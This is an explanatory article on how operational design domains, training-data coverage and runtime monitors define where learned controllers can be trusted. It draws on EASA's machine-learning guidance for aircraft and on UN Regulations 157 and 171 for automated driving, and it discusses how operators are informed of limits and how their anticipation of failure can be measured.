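# Telling operators where a learned controller can be relied on: operational design domains and training coverage

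## What is a learned controller's operating envelope, and why must operators be told of it?

A learned controller is a control system whose mapping from inputs to actions comes from data or simulated experience rather than rules written by an engineer. The data may be recordings of human pilots or labelled camera images. The experience may be trial and error in a simulator, which is called reinforcement learning. Aviation guidance began to address reinforcement learning only recently, in the proposed third issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on AI (EASA, 2026).

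Often only part of the system is learned. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes TaxiNet, a network that Boeing supplied for keeping an aircraft on a runway's centreline. The network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the line and at what angle it is heading. A handwritten controller then turns those two numbers into steering. Such hybrids also count as learned controllers, because the rest of the system depends on the learned part's output.

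The operator is the person who uses or supervises the controller in service, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller, a remote pilot or a driver. EASA calls this person the "end user" in its guidance. The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the controller to work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an envelope as a list of parameters, each with a range of allowed values. Some parameters concern the surroundings, such as wind and light. Others concern the aircraft's state, such as altitude or pitch, or the health of its parts. EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole AI-based system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for its machine-learning component, whereas the road-vehicle standard from SAE International, where the term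 ODD originated, applies it to a whole driving feature.

Training coverage is how much of the envelope the training data or simulated experience sampled, and how densely. Engineers have several formulas for measuring it. An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the data the model learned from. A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks during operation whether conditions, inputs or outputs stay within set bounds. A simple one might compare the measured wind with a limit and turn on a warning light when the wind exceeds it.

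### A landing controller with six limits

A hypothetical learned controller lands an aircraft using a forward camera. Its manufacturer declares an envelope in six parameters: sun angle, visibility, crosswind, approach angle, runway marking and precipitation. Low sun can dazzle the camera, and rain can blur the image. The approach angle changes the shape of the runway in the image, and the painted markings are features the network can detect. Crosswind pushes the aircraft sideways, so it has to point to one side of the runway while flying towards it. The manufacturer sets a crosswind limit of 15 knots and requires visibility of at least 3,000 m.

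Research systems of this type have similar envelopes. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents image datasets for automated landing, includes approach geometry, runway type, time of day and weather, because these affect what an optical sensor picks up. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), experts start from six geometric ranges that form an approach cone, then translate the envelope into properties of the images. Those ranges suit an engineer assembling a dataset, whereas a pilot can look up most of the six parameters in the hypothetical example before the approach or see them from the cockpit.

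The declared envelope can include conditions that the training data did not cover, and the training data can cover conditions outside the envelope.

| Conditions | Example | What it means for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the envelope, covered by the data | Crosswind 6 knots, visibility 9,000 m, dry. Training included thousands of such approaches. | Use the controller, with normal supervision. |
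| Inside the envelope, not covered | Crosswind 14 knots and visibility 3,200 m. Each value is within its limit, but almost no training approach combined them. | The limits permit use and the instruments give no cause for alarm. Only the manufacturer's information about the data can reveal the gap. |
| Outside the envelope, covered | Crosswind 18 knots. Simulated training went up to 20, but the manufacturer declared 15. | Do not use the controller, even though it may well cope. |
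| Outside the envelope, not covered | Crosswind 25 knots in heavy snow. Training included nothing similar. | Do not engage the controller. If it is already flying, take over. |

A pilot can check the wind against the 15-knot limit, but no cockpit instrument shows what the training data covered. The part of the envelope without training coverage is therefore the most awkward of the four regions, because an operator who follows every limit can still end up there. One remedy is to shrink the envelope to fit the data. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off function specified for altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The designers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the learned model to sea level and above.

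Shrinking the ranges works only when the designers have listed the right parameters. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that fall inside an envelope as written but would fall outside it if the designers had included some further parameter. Their example is air temperature, which a flight envelope of altitude and airspeed omits. In the landing example, all six parameters are well within limits on a clear, calm winter morning when ploughs have cleared the runway and snow covers the fields around it. But if the training images all showed green or brown countryside, the camera is producing pictures unlike any of them, and a runtime monitor that checks the six parameters would not detect this.

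The opposite mismatch, where training data covers conditions outside the envelope, also occurs in practice. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked 12,212 synthetic runway images against the approach cone for which they were building a runway detector. They found that 7,868, about 64 percent, lay inside the cone, and discarded the rest before training. A manufacturer might keep such images for robustness and still declare the narrower envelope, perhaps because the aircraft has a lower wind limit or because the test evidence stops at 15 knots. If the controller then lands well a few times at 18 knots, the operator may come to see the limit as too cautious, even though those landings are little evidence of how the controller would perform at 25 knots.

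Coverage does not guarantee good performance, either. Dario and colleagues tested their detector on 2,212 images of runways that were not in its training data, and it made an error on about 20 percent of them. They then filtered the images by whether the aircraft was inside the approach cone and whether brightness, saturation and two other image properties were typical of the training set. Calculated from their figures, the error rate on images that passed both checks was still about 19.5 percent. The checks were crude, the network was small and the standard for a correct detection was strict, so this error rate should not be applied to a certified product. The test also covered only perception, with no aircraft under control. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a system is safe whenever its inputs resemble its training data.

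*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that robots trained by imitation may fail outside their training distribution, but that an observation that merely looks different may be harmless. Training coverage is therefore fairly rough evidence of where a controller might fail.

### Why the boundary does not show in the controller's behaviour

A trained network computes a number from any image of the right size. In the landing example, a 16-knot crosswind doesn't trigger any check, because the 15-knot limit is in the manual but not in the network's calculations. Unless engineers add a runtime monitor, the controller keeps issuing commands outside its envelope at the same rate and in the same form as inside it.

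When a landing controller meets conditions unlike its training data, its commands may become jerky or strange, but they may also look normal. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) disputes the common belief that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. It reports that as inputs move further from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input. The paper studies predictions, not flight control, so applying its finding to a landing controller is an inference. The controller's equivalent of that constant would be something like an average command, a gentle descent with a small correction. This would look like routine flying from the cockpit, but the correction would be too small in a strong crosswind.

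TaxiNet's design suggests a second way a wrong command can look normal. If the network places the centreline two metres to the left of its true position, the handwritten controller steers smoothly towards the wrong line. The system then fails Boeing's requirement to stay within 1.5 metres of the true centreline, but nothing in the steering shows it. A pilot who looks out of the window may notice the offset, but the view is less help in poor visibility, when a correct estimate matters most.

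Operators also cannot safely infer the boundary from what they would find difficult. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) studied a network that steers a simulated aircraft along a runway. Reachability analysis starts from a failure, in this case leaving the runway, and works out every starting position that leads to it. From one such position the aircraft taxied correctly in the morning but ran off the runway at night, which is roughly what a person would expect. In other situations darkness seemed to help, because the camera no longer picked up a runway marking that had been causing errors. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) also traced some failures of the taxiing network TaxiNet to well-lit runway markings, while the aircraft's own evening shadow across the runway had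 little effect. A human pilot would probably have guessed the reverse on both counts. These are simulations of one narrow task, and another network would have different weak spots, which is itself a reason to doubt general intuitions about which conditions make vision-based controllers fail.

Pilots can't rely on experience alone to find these failures. According to the 2022 taxiing study, random sampling rarely exposes failures this subtle. A pilot's ordinary flights are a much smaller sample than a simulator can produce, and most take place in easy conditions. A hundred good landings in light wind will raise a pilot's confidence, which is justified for light wind, but they add little information about landing in haze with a 14-knot wind.

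The outside analysts in the 2020 TaxiNet study were at first in a comparable position, because Boeing gave them the network without describing the images used to train it. But they could use a simulator to vary the time of day and the starting position and search systematically for failures, while an operator gets one approach at a time and cannot rerun it.

So operators have to get this information from the people who built and tested the controller, from a runtime monitor, or from both, rather than from the controller's visible behaviour. An EASA paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization lists a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs among the things that users need to understand. Assumptions are probably the hardest of these to disclose. A crosswind limit can be printed on a placard, but a manufacturer that assumed there would be no snow on the ground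 can disclose this only after noticing that it made the assumption.

Operators should be told of the envelope even if a monitor is designed to hand back control whenever the controller leaves it. A monitor can check only what its designers thought to measure, and Kaakai and colleagues warn that novelty data may escape detection in operation for that reason. A pilot who receives control at short notice also does better if they expected it.

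### How to measure whether operators anticipate failure

Telling operators about the envelope is useful only if it changes what they expect and do. Anticipation is an operator's ability to say or show, before the event, that the system will fail or hand back control. EASA defines situation awareness as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. Anticipation is close to the last of these, applied to the automation's performance.

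The most direct measure is to have operators predict whether the controller will succeed. An experimenter pauses a simulated approach as the crosswind rises through 13 knots and asks the operator whether the controller will complete the landing. The percentage of correct predictions can mislead. Suppose the controller fails on 5 of 20 approaches. An operator who always predicts success is right 75 percent of the time but anticipates none of the failures, while one who always predicts failure catches all 5 but raises 15 false alarms. A useful score therefore reports both the failures the operator foresaw and the successes the operator wrongly expected to fail. Scoring cannot correct for the fact that the question itself prompts operators to think about failure, which they might not do unasked.

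Researchers can measure when a pilot takes over without prompting the pilot. A pilot who takes control while the wind is still building and the aircraft is still on the centreline appears to have anticipated the problem. Taking control two seconds after a request to intervene, the signal that the human must take over, mainly shows that the pilot was alert. An early takeover alone isn't enough to show anticipation, because a nervous pilot takes over early on every approach. Researchers need to compare takeover times on approaches where the controller would have failed with those on approaches where it would have succeeded.

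Eye-tracking can show where an operator looks before the event. If a pilot checks the wind readout more often as gusts strengthen, that suggests the pilot knows wind matters. But a pilot can look at the readout without understanding it, so the lack of a glance may be stronger evidence than a glance. A pilot who never checked the wind, and did not hear it from the tower, is very unlikely to have foreseen a wind-related failure.

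A fourth measure is appropriate reliance, which means using the controller where it performs well and taking over where it does not. EASA defines over-reliance as excessive dependence on or trust in the system. The opposite error, under-reliance, is leaving a capable system switched off. Researchers have to choose whether to score pilots against the declared envelope or the controller's actual performance, because two experiments that choose differently could report opposite results from identical behaviour. In the landing example, a pilot who switches the controller off at 18 knots is correct according to the envelope, but the controller would probably have coped, so scoring against actual performance would count the same decision as under-reliance.

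Many studies also ask people how much they trust the system, but their answers are weaker evidence. A rating of five out of seven averages over all the conditions the person has in mind, so it does not show whether trust is high at 6 knots and low at 20, which is what matters. Ratings can also differ from behaviour. EASA defines reliance as choosing "to depend on or to trust in" the system, but a busy pilot may leave a controller engaged without trusting it, and a pilot who does trust it may still watch the wind closely.

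A wrong quiz answer is informative, because a pilot who believes the crosswind limit is 25 knots will probably not take over at 16. A correct answer shows only that the pilot can remember the number in a quiet room. The same pilot, talking to the tower late in an approach, may fail to notice a wind of 13 knots gusting to 17 or to connect it with that number. A pilot could also recite all six limits and still have no reason to expect trouble at 14 knots in 3,200 m visibility.

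## How does aviation guidance define the envelope of a machine-learning component?

The main European text on this question is the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It consists largely of numbered objectives for the "applicant", the company seeking approval for a system. For many of them, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", its current idea of how an applicant could meet the objective. The paper is not binding, and EASA says the objectives are not yet definitive guidance. But EASA can apply them to a particular certification project through a document called a certification review item, so manufacturers have good reason to follow them.

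Issue 2 covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or act under the oversight of a person who can override them at any time (Level 2). The hypothetical landing controller belongs in Level 2 if a pilot watches it throughout. The guidance applies only to models that learn from datasets and stop learning before approval. It would therefore apply to a controller that learned from recorded approaches, but not to one that learned by trial and error in a simulator. EASA also says it will not initially accept learned parts at the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft equipment. The required level depends on how critical the application is to safety, and a learned controller that lands an airliner with no independent backup would probably need one of those two.

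### From the whole system to the learned component

An applicant begins with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, what they want to achieve with it, and how they and the system divide the tasks. The applicant also records the expertise it assumes each user has and describes both normal scenarios and those in which the system performs badly. The concept of operations contains the operational domain (OD) of the whole system. For the landing controller, the OD is the list of six limits as a pilot would read them.

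Aviation engineers have long written down such conditions. The European certification specifications for large aeroplanes require a manufacturer to identify the aeroplane's operating and environmental conditions. EASA introduced the term OD because it considered existing practice too informal for systems built from data. It then added the ODD because a system-level list is too coarse for choosing training images. The ODD applies to what EASA calls the AI/ML constituent, which contains the trained model and the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

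An ODD specifies parameters, their ranges, and the distribution of values within each range. Suppose two manufacturers both declare crosswinds from 0 to 15 knots, but one expects winds spread evenly across that range while the other expects nine approaches in ten to have less than 5 knots. Their ODDs differ and call for different training data, but a pilot who reads only the limits cannot tell the two products apart.

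The ODD often has parameters that would mean little to a pilot, such as image brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes in a camera. Its ranges can be narrower than those of the OD if the model performs well enough in only part of the OD. In exceptional cases they can be wider, if the extra data improve the model. Under objective DA-03, the applicant traces each ODD parameter back to the OD parameter it came from, where there is one. Specialists then review, under objective DA-07, whether the parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them are correct and complete. In that review, the specialists would have to notice that the landing controller's list leaves out snow on the surrounding fields.

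### Deriving the crosswind limit

EASA states what the applicant should produce but largely leaves the method open. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step method from the German Aerospace Center (DLR): write the concept of operations, define the OD in a table, break the system down into functions, define the ODD of the learned component, and use that ODD to guide the component's design, especially its choice of inputs. The example below applies the method to the landing controller's crosswind limit, using invented numbers.

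In the concept of operations, the manufacturer describes an approach in which the pilot engages the controller, watches it and stays ready to take over. Werner and colleagues also want scenarios in which the system is outside its intended conditions, to show the fallback. In one such scenario, the crosswind might rise from 12 knots to 17, and the pilot would then fly the rest of the approach by hand. The manufacturer then adds a row for crosswind to the OD table, with a range of 0 to 15 knots. In the third step, the manufacturer divides landing into finding the runway in the camera image, working out steering commands and moving the control surfaces, and gives the first two functions to the learned component.

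The fourth step is harder, because this component receives images and has no wind reading. Crosswind affects it through the direction in which the camera points. To stay lined up with the runway, the aircraft turns its nose into the wind until the sideways part of its own speed cancels the crosswind. The angle θ between its heading and the runway direction satisfies

sin θ = crosswind ÷ airspeed.

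A 15-knot crosswind gives a heading angle of about 8.6 degrees at an airspeed of 100 knots and about 6.6 degrees at 130 knots. If the aircraft approaches at 100 to 130 knots, the ODD must include heading angles of up to 8.6 degrees on either side. The engineers might train the model on angles of up to 12 degrees, so that a gust does not immediately give the camera a view unlike any in the data. They also specify how often each angle should occur.

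The angle depends on airspeed as well as wind, so the 15-knot wind limit alone does not determine it. A lighter version of the aircraft that approaches at 80 knots would have to point about 10.8 degrees off the runway direction in the same wind. To install the controller in that version, the manufacturer would have to re-examine the ODD even though the wind limit in the pilot's manual had not changed.

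The engineers now look at combinations, including the strong crosswind with poor visibility that the training data in the previous section barely covered. Suppose they find few images with angles above 6 degrees when visibility is below 4,000 m. They can obtain more images, or they can make one range depend on the other, as EASA allows in both the OD and the ODD. If they make the ranges dependent, the ODD permits angles of up to 6 degrees in visibility below 4,000 m. At 100 knots, a 6-degree angle corresponds to a crosswind of about 10.5 knots, so the manual can give pilots a limit of 10 knots in those conditions.

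In the fifth step, the engineers might decide to add measured crosswind to the network's inputs. The ODD would then need to account for errors in the wind measurement.

Werner and colleagues tried their method on PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress data. The related system ACAS X stores its advice to pilots as precalculated data, which are hard to fit into the memory of certified avionics. The method produced a more detailed ODD than earlier work on the same application. The added detail is useful for engineers, but it does not show that the ODD is complete. Compression is probably also an easier case than landing by camera, because engineers can compare the network with the original data, whereas nobody has the correct answers for every view of every runway. The method covers only some of EASA's objectives, and Werner and colleagues say it is not enough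 for a complete safety argument.

### Choosing the data and checking the inputs

Engineers use the finished ODD to select data during development. Under Objective DM-01, the applicant collects training, validation and test data in accordance with the ODD. If there are few real recordings for part of the ODD, EASA suggests altering existing images or adding synthetic ones. A later section covers how to measure whether the resulting data represent the ODD well enough.

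The ODD also supplies the limits for monitoring in service. Under objective EXP-05, the system should be able to check that its inputs stay within the ODD in range and distribution. EXP-06 adds a check on the outputs, EXP-07 adds a check on the model's confidence in them, and EXP-08 calls for recording the results. The distribution check is the hardest to turn into a cockpit warning, because a monitor can compare a single wind reading with the 15-knot limit but needs data from many flights to assess a distribution. An airline that serves a windy coastal airport could stay within the limit on every approach and still fly half of them in winds above 12 knots, where the training data were thin. EASA expects the manufacturer to look for such drift in recorded data, which would help pilots on later flights more than the pilot flying at the time.

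Even a perfect range check misses some problems. Kaakai and colleagues sort the data a component may encounter into categories. The table below applies these categories to the landing controller, including its new limit for low visibility. EASA defines outlier, inlier and novelty similarly.

| Category | Meaning | Landing example | Result of checking the declared ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and away from its limits | Crosswind 6 knots, visibility 9,000 m | Within limits |
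| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Crosswind exactly 15 knots, everything else mid-range | Just within limits |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits together, in conditions the designers intend | Crosswind 10 knots, visibility 3,000 m | Just within limits |
| Outlier | Outside at least one range | Crosswind 18 knots | Outside limits |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | A crosswind of 10 metres per second (19 knots) that the software reads as 10 knots | Within limits, wrongly |
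| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because the designers omitted a parameter | Clear runway, snow-covered fields | Within limits, although the view is unfamiliar |

The last two rows are the most troublesome for a pilot because the monitor would report that everything is in order. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent sources to catch inliers. In the example, a pilot makes this comparison on hearing "crosswind 19 knots" from the tower while the display shows 10. Novelty has no equally good remedy. It sometimes pushes an output outside its plausible range, where a monitor can catch it, but otherwise developers have to find the missing parameter during development.

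Kaakai and colleagues also separate the ODD of the model from the slightly larger ODD of the constituent around it. They require that the model not receive inputs outside its own ODD, so the surrounding code has to detect such inputs and respond, perhaps by switching to another function. If the landing controller's model could handle up to 12 knots but the constituent's ODD extended to 15, something other than the model would have to fly the aircraft between 12 and 15 knots. A pilot who had read only the 15-knot limit would not expect the behaviour to change at 12, so a manufacturer using this arrangement ought to explain the switch as well as the outer limit.

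Limits can also change after the system enters service. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, designers set a maximum take-off speed of Mach 0.4 and then discover that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed it. They must either exclude those aircraft or extend the range to Mach 0.5. Operators would need to know about either decision, because a limit they learned in initial training might be out of date. The categories come from committee work and worked examples, and Kaakai and colleagues did not test whether engineers who use them find more problems.

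### What EASA would have the operator told

EASA lists finding the model's boundaries and areas of poor performance as reasons to explain a system to developers and investigators. For people who use the system in operation, the reasons it lists are building trust, anticipating the system's behaviour and understanding its decisions. This division is a little strange, because a pilot can hardly anticipate a failure without knowing something about where the boundaries are.

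Objective EXP-12 comes closest to supplying that knowledge. Under it, the explanation given to users should help them judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. EASA's examples of what the explanation could contain include a clear overview of the assumptions and context behind the system's training. For the landing controller, this overview might state that most training approaches had crosswinds below 8 knots, that all the runways were paved, and that no image showed snow on the ground. The last item would alert a pilot to a gap that the six limits do not show. However, EASA presents its examples as a first set of criteria that an explanation might include, so an applicant could argue that it had met the objective without disclosing anything about the training data. EASA also leaves the format open, so one manufacturer might publish a chart of wind against visibility, with shading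 where training data is sparse, while another writes a single sentence in an appendix.

Objectives EXP-15 and EXP-16 cover the timing of explanations and the provision of further detail on request. EASA distinguishes between what users learn before operation and the information the system gives them during it. It calls the earlier knowledge "latent explainability", meaning that a pilot learns in training how the system works and later uses that knowledge to interpret what it does. During operation, EASA wants the system to inform the user before an action that affects the flight, partly so that the user has time to react and is not startled. It also accepts that explaining an action as it happens may have no benefit in a time-critical situation.

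In the last minute of an approach, these provisions rely heavily on prior training. If the controller lets the aircraft begin to drift sideways at 200 feet, the pilot has no time to read an explanation. It helps if the pilot learned weeks earlier that gusty crosswinds cause this and remembers it at that moment. EASA plausibly assumes that such knowledge will help the pilot understand what is happening in flight. The objectives do not specify how soon the knowledge fades or how often to refresh it.

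EXP-18 is more practical, stating that training and instructions should include procedures for handling the outputs of the ODD monitor and the confidence monitor. The landing controller's manual might include a procedure for the pilot to prepare for manual flight if a wind caution appears above 1,000 feet, and to abandon the approach if it appears lower. Such a procedure works even if the pilot does not know why the wind is a problem, but it does not help when the monitor gives no warning.

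Under EXP-19, users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. EASA does not specify how many seconds that requires or how close to a limit the system may come before it has to inform the user. If the monitor warned only when the crosswind passed 15 knots, it would satisfy the plain wording of EXP-05, which concerns whether inputs are inside the boundaries, but the pilot might want to know at 13 knots that the wind is rising. Whether the later warning is "timely" depends on the aircraft's height and how long a pilot needs to take over, and the applicant would have to make that case to EASA.

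The least developed part of the guidance is how to prove that operators understand what they are told. EASA's means of compliance for EXP-11 says that users should be able to perceive an explanation correctly and understand it in the context of their task. Under EXP-17, the applicant is to ensure that the explanation is valid. Neither sets a test, a number of participants or a pass mark. An applicant could therefore show that a statement about training data is true and clearly written without showing that pilots who read it expect failures where the component is likely to fail. To show that, the applicant would need to run trials using the measures from the previous section, such as predictions of failure or the timing of takeovers.

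Existing rules fill part of this gap for pilots. The European specification for the flight decks of large aeroplanes requires a design that limits crew errors and helps crews manage those that still occur, and the accompanying guidance recommends ways to assess this. EASA considers these provisions a valid starting point for AI. It reports no equivalent for air traffic control, where the rules require a safety assessment of changes to equipment but set no human-factors requirements for its design. An air traffic controller who uses a learned tool therefore depends more than a pilot does on guidance that is still voluntary.

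### What has changed since 2024

EASA is still turning the concept paper into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal responds to the section of the EU's AI Act on high-risk systems and is meant to create a common framework for aviation. The consultation lasted three months, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported at its launch. The notice invites comments on a draft and places no obligations on manufacturers.

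The proposal probably keeps the main features of Issue 2. EASA's plan for the rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, says the work will build on that issue. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez lists the operational domain and human-centred design among the proposal's main subjects. Neither source shows whether the proposal makes information about training data compulsory, which would be the most important change for operators. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. Those rules would determine what a pilot's manual or an air traffic controller's training course must contain.

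EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement, this version adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also adds Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the user may supervise remotely or be absent. The announcement includes no change to the definition of the ODD or to the objectives on informing users.

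Both additions nevertheless make those parts of Issue 2 harder to apply. Reinforcement learning starts without a fixed dataset that an engineer could compare with the ODD. The controller practises in a simulator, and its own actions partly determine which situations it meets. Even with the simulated crosswind set to between 0 and 15 knots, the controller might get little practice at 14 knots close to the ground if its early versions usually crashed before getting there. An overview of the controller's training, written for the pilot, would have to describe the situations the controller met as well as those the simulator allowed.

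EXP-19 assumes that someone can take corrective action, which is harder to ensure at Level 3. In Issue 2, EASA already anticipated that a remote user who supervises several aircraft without watching each one continuously would need enough information to override a decision when necessary. This supervisor starts out knowing less about the wind at any one airport than a pilot in the cockpit does, so a message that reaches the pilot in time may be too late for the supervisor. If nobody supervises the flight, EASA sees no need for explanations to an end user, and safety depends on what the system does by itself at the edge of its envelope.

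Neither draft had become a rule by September 2026. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) still described them as a proposed amendment and a proposed issue. The paper recommends questions that authorities can already ask applicants, including where the boundaries of the intended operational domain are, what the system should not be used for, and whether the role the applicant expects a human to play is realistic in abnormal operations. These questions are simpler than the numbered objectives, but written answers to them would make a good first draft of what to tell operators.

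SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, are jointly writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, alongside EASA's guidance. Werner and colleagues expected its first publication in 2026. Its concept of the ODD is similar to EASA's, and Kaakai and colleagues describe their categories of data as one of its foundations. EASA's objectives define what an applicant should achieve, while the standard is meant to set out a process for achieving it. American manufacturers could use the same process, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would have to accept it as evidence, as EASA would in Europe. In 2023 Kaakai and colleagues noted that existing aviation standards had no process for developing the ODD of a learned component or checking how fully the data cover it. Until the new standard supplies one that regulators accept, each applicant has to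 justify its own.

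## How do road-vehicle rules define the envelope, and what must drivers be told?

J3016, SAE International's standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to function. These conditions include limits on weather, place and time of day, as well as traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. One car can have several features with different ODDs, such as one feature for motorways and another for parking. The definition includes nothing about data, so it applies equally to handwritten and learned systems.

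J3016 also sorts features into levels by how the person and the system share the driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both. At both levels the driver supervises throughout and has to notice problems without waiting for a warning. At Level 3 the system does all the driving inside its ODD, and the driver may stop watching the road but has to respond to a request to intervene. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without that response. A Level 5 system has no ODD limits on where and when it can drive. This scale is separate from EASA's levels, and a landing controller that a pilot watches throughout is closest to SAE Level 2.

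The level of automation affects what a driver needs to know. At Level 2 the car may leave its operational design domain without any signal, so the driver has to recognise the boundary. At Level 3 the driver depends on the system to recognise it, and mainly needs to know what a takeover request looks like and how much time there is to respond.

### A sample ODD for a motorway feature

PAS 1883, published by the British standards body BSI in 2020, gives manufacturers a common vocabulary for describing an ODD, as does ISO 34503, the international standard that followed in 2023. Both sort conditions into scenery (the road and its fixed surroundings), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own motion). The manufacturer sets the actual limits. The table uses these three headings to describe an invented motorway feature.

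| Heading | Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Motorway with a barrier between directions | Any other road |
| Scenery | Lane markings | Visible on both sides of the lane | Missing, or temporary markings at roadworks |
| Scenery | Structures | Bridges and tunnels | Toll plazas |
| Environment | Rain | Up to 5 mm an hour | Heavier rain, snow or hail |
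| Environment | Visibility | At least 200 m | Less than 200 m |
| Environment | Light | Daylight, or night with headlights on | Low sun directly ahead |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic | Cars, lorries, motorcycles | Pedestrians or animals on the carriageway |
| Dynamic elements | Own vehicle | Up to 110 km/h, no trailer | Faster, or towing |

A driver can check most of these rows by looking through the windscreen. Rain is an exception because a driver cannot tell 4 mm an hour from 6, so the manual would need a substitute such as wiper speed. Like the landing controller's six limits, the rows also permit difficult combinations. For example, they allow a night drive in moderate rain, when headlights reflecting off the wet road may hide its markings from a camera.

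### Reaching the end of the ODD under Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which correspond to SAE Level 3 and steer and control speed within a lane while the driver does something else. The regulation first entered into force in January 2021, and a United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a system that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a stopping place.

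The regulation fixes part of the envelope for every manufacturer. The system may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates opposing directions. Other limits depend on the equipment. A car approved for 110 km/h needs sensors that reliably detect objects at least 110 m ahead, and it must slow down when conditions shorten that range. If spray reduced the range to 75 m, the same scale would give a speed of about 90 km/h. The driver would notice the car slowing but might not know that it was close to a limit.

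The operating conditions also include the driver's state. The system may start only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. To treat the driver as available, it must have detected at least two signs in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement.

When any of the operating conditions is no longer met, the system normally issues a transition demand, the UN term for a request to intervene. The timing depends on the cause.

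| Cause | Example for the motorway feature | When the demand begins | If the driver does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned event | The exit on the chosen route | Early enough for the car to stop by itself before the exit | The car begins to stop, 10 seconds after the demand at the earliest |
| Unplanned event | Markings missing after resurfacing | When the system detects it | As above |
| Failure | One camera stops working | When the system detects it | As above |
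| Severe failure | Loss of an essential control unit | When the system detects it | The car may begin to stop at once |
| Driver not in position | Belt unbuckled, or driver out of the seat for more than a second | When the system detects it | The car begins to stop, 10 seconds after the demand at the earliest |

The automatic stop is called a minimum-risk manoeuvre. The system is meant to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and turns on the hazard lights. The car stops on the hard shoulder or in its own lane, depending on its abilities and the traffic. The driver can end the manoeuvre by taking over, but once the car has stopped, the system will not work again until the engine is next started.

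These figures give a minimum distance for a planned event. At 110 km/h a car covers 30.6 m every second, or about 306 m in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes

v² ÷ 2a = 30.6² ÷ 8 ≈ 117 m.

So if the car holds its speed during the demand, the demand has to begin at least 423 m before the exit. The manufacturer could give the driver more time by making the car brake more gently or start the demand earlier.

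An unplanned event leaves much less time. Suppose the motorway feature detects that the lane markings end 110 m ahead. At 110 km/h the car gets there in 3.6 seconds. The system must continue to operate during the transition demand, so if the driver does nothing and the car keeps its speed, it travels 196 m without markings before the stopping manoeuvre may begin and about 117 m more while braking. The system may slow down earlier, which shortens both distances, but it still has to steer outside its declared ODD while it waits for the driver. A manufacturer that uses a learned camera system therefore has good reason to train it on roads without markings, even though the ODD excludes them.

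During the demand, the driver sees a picture of hands on a steering wheel and hears a sound or feels a vibration. The warning must become stronger within four seconds, and any film or game on the car's own screens stops immediately. Taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road.

Paragraph 6.4 of Regulation 157 lists what the system must indicate to the driver, but the list does not include the reason for a demand to take over. The manufacturer declares to the approval authority which types of situation trigger a demand, and the car's data recorder stores whether the cause was a planned event, an unplanned event or a failure. An investigator can therefore learn afterwards what kind of problem the system detected, while the driver may have been told only to take the wheel. That is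 probably enough if the driver can see roadworks ahead, but if the system has lost track of faint markings in low sun, knowing the reason would help the driver decide where to look.

### What Regulation 171 requires on limits

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 driver assistance, in which the driver remains responsible throughout. It uses the term "system boundaries" instead of ODD. These are the measurable limits within which the manufacturer designed the system to assist the driver, and any conditions that affect its ability to work as intended.

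The regulation sets stricter requirements for informing the driver than Regulation 157 does, as one would expect when the driver has to supervise the system. If the system detects that it is approaching a boundary, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time". The regulation doesn't specify this in seconds, much as EASA leaves "timely" undefined. If the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must notify the driver immediately, go into stand-by and withdraw its assistance in a way the driver can control.

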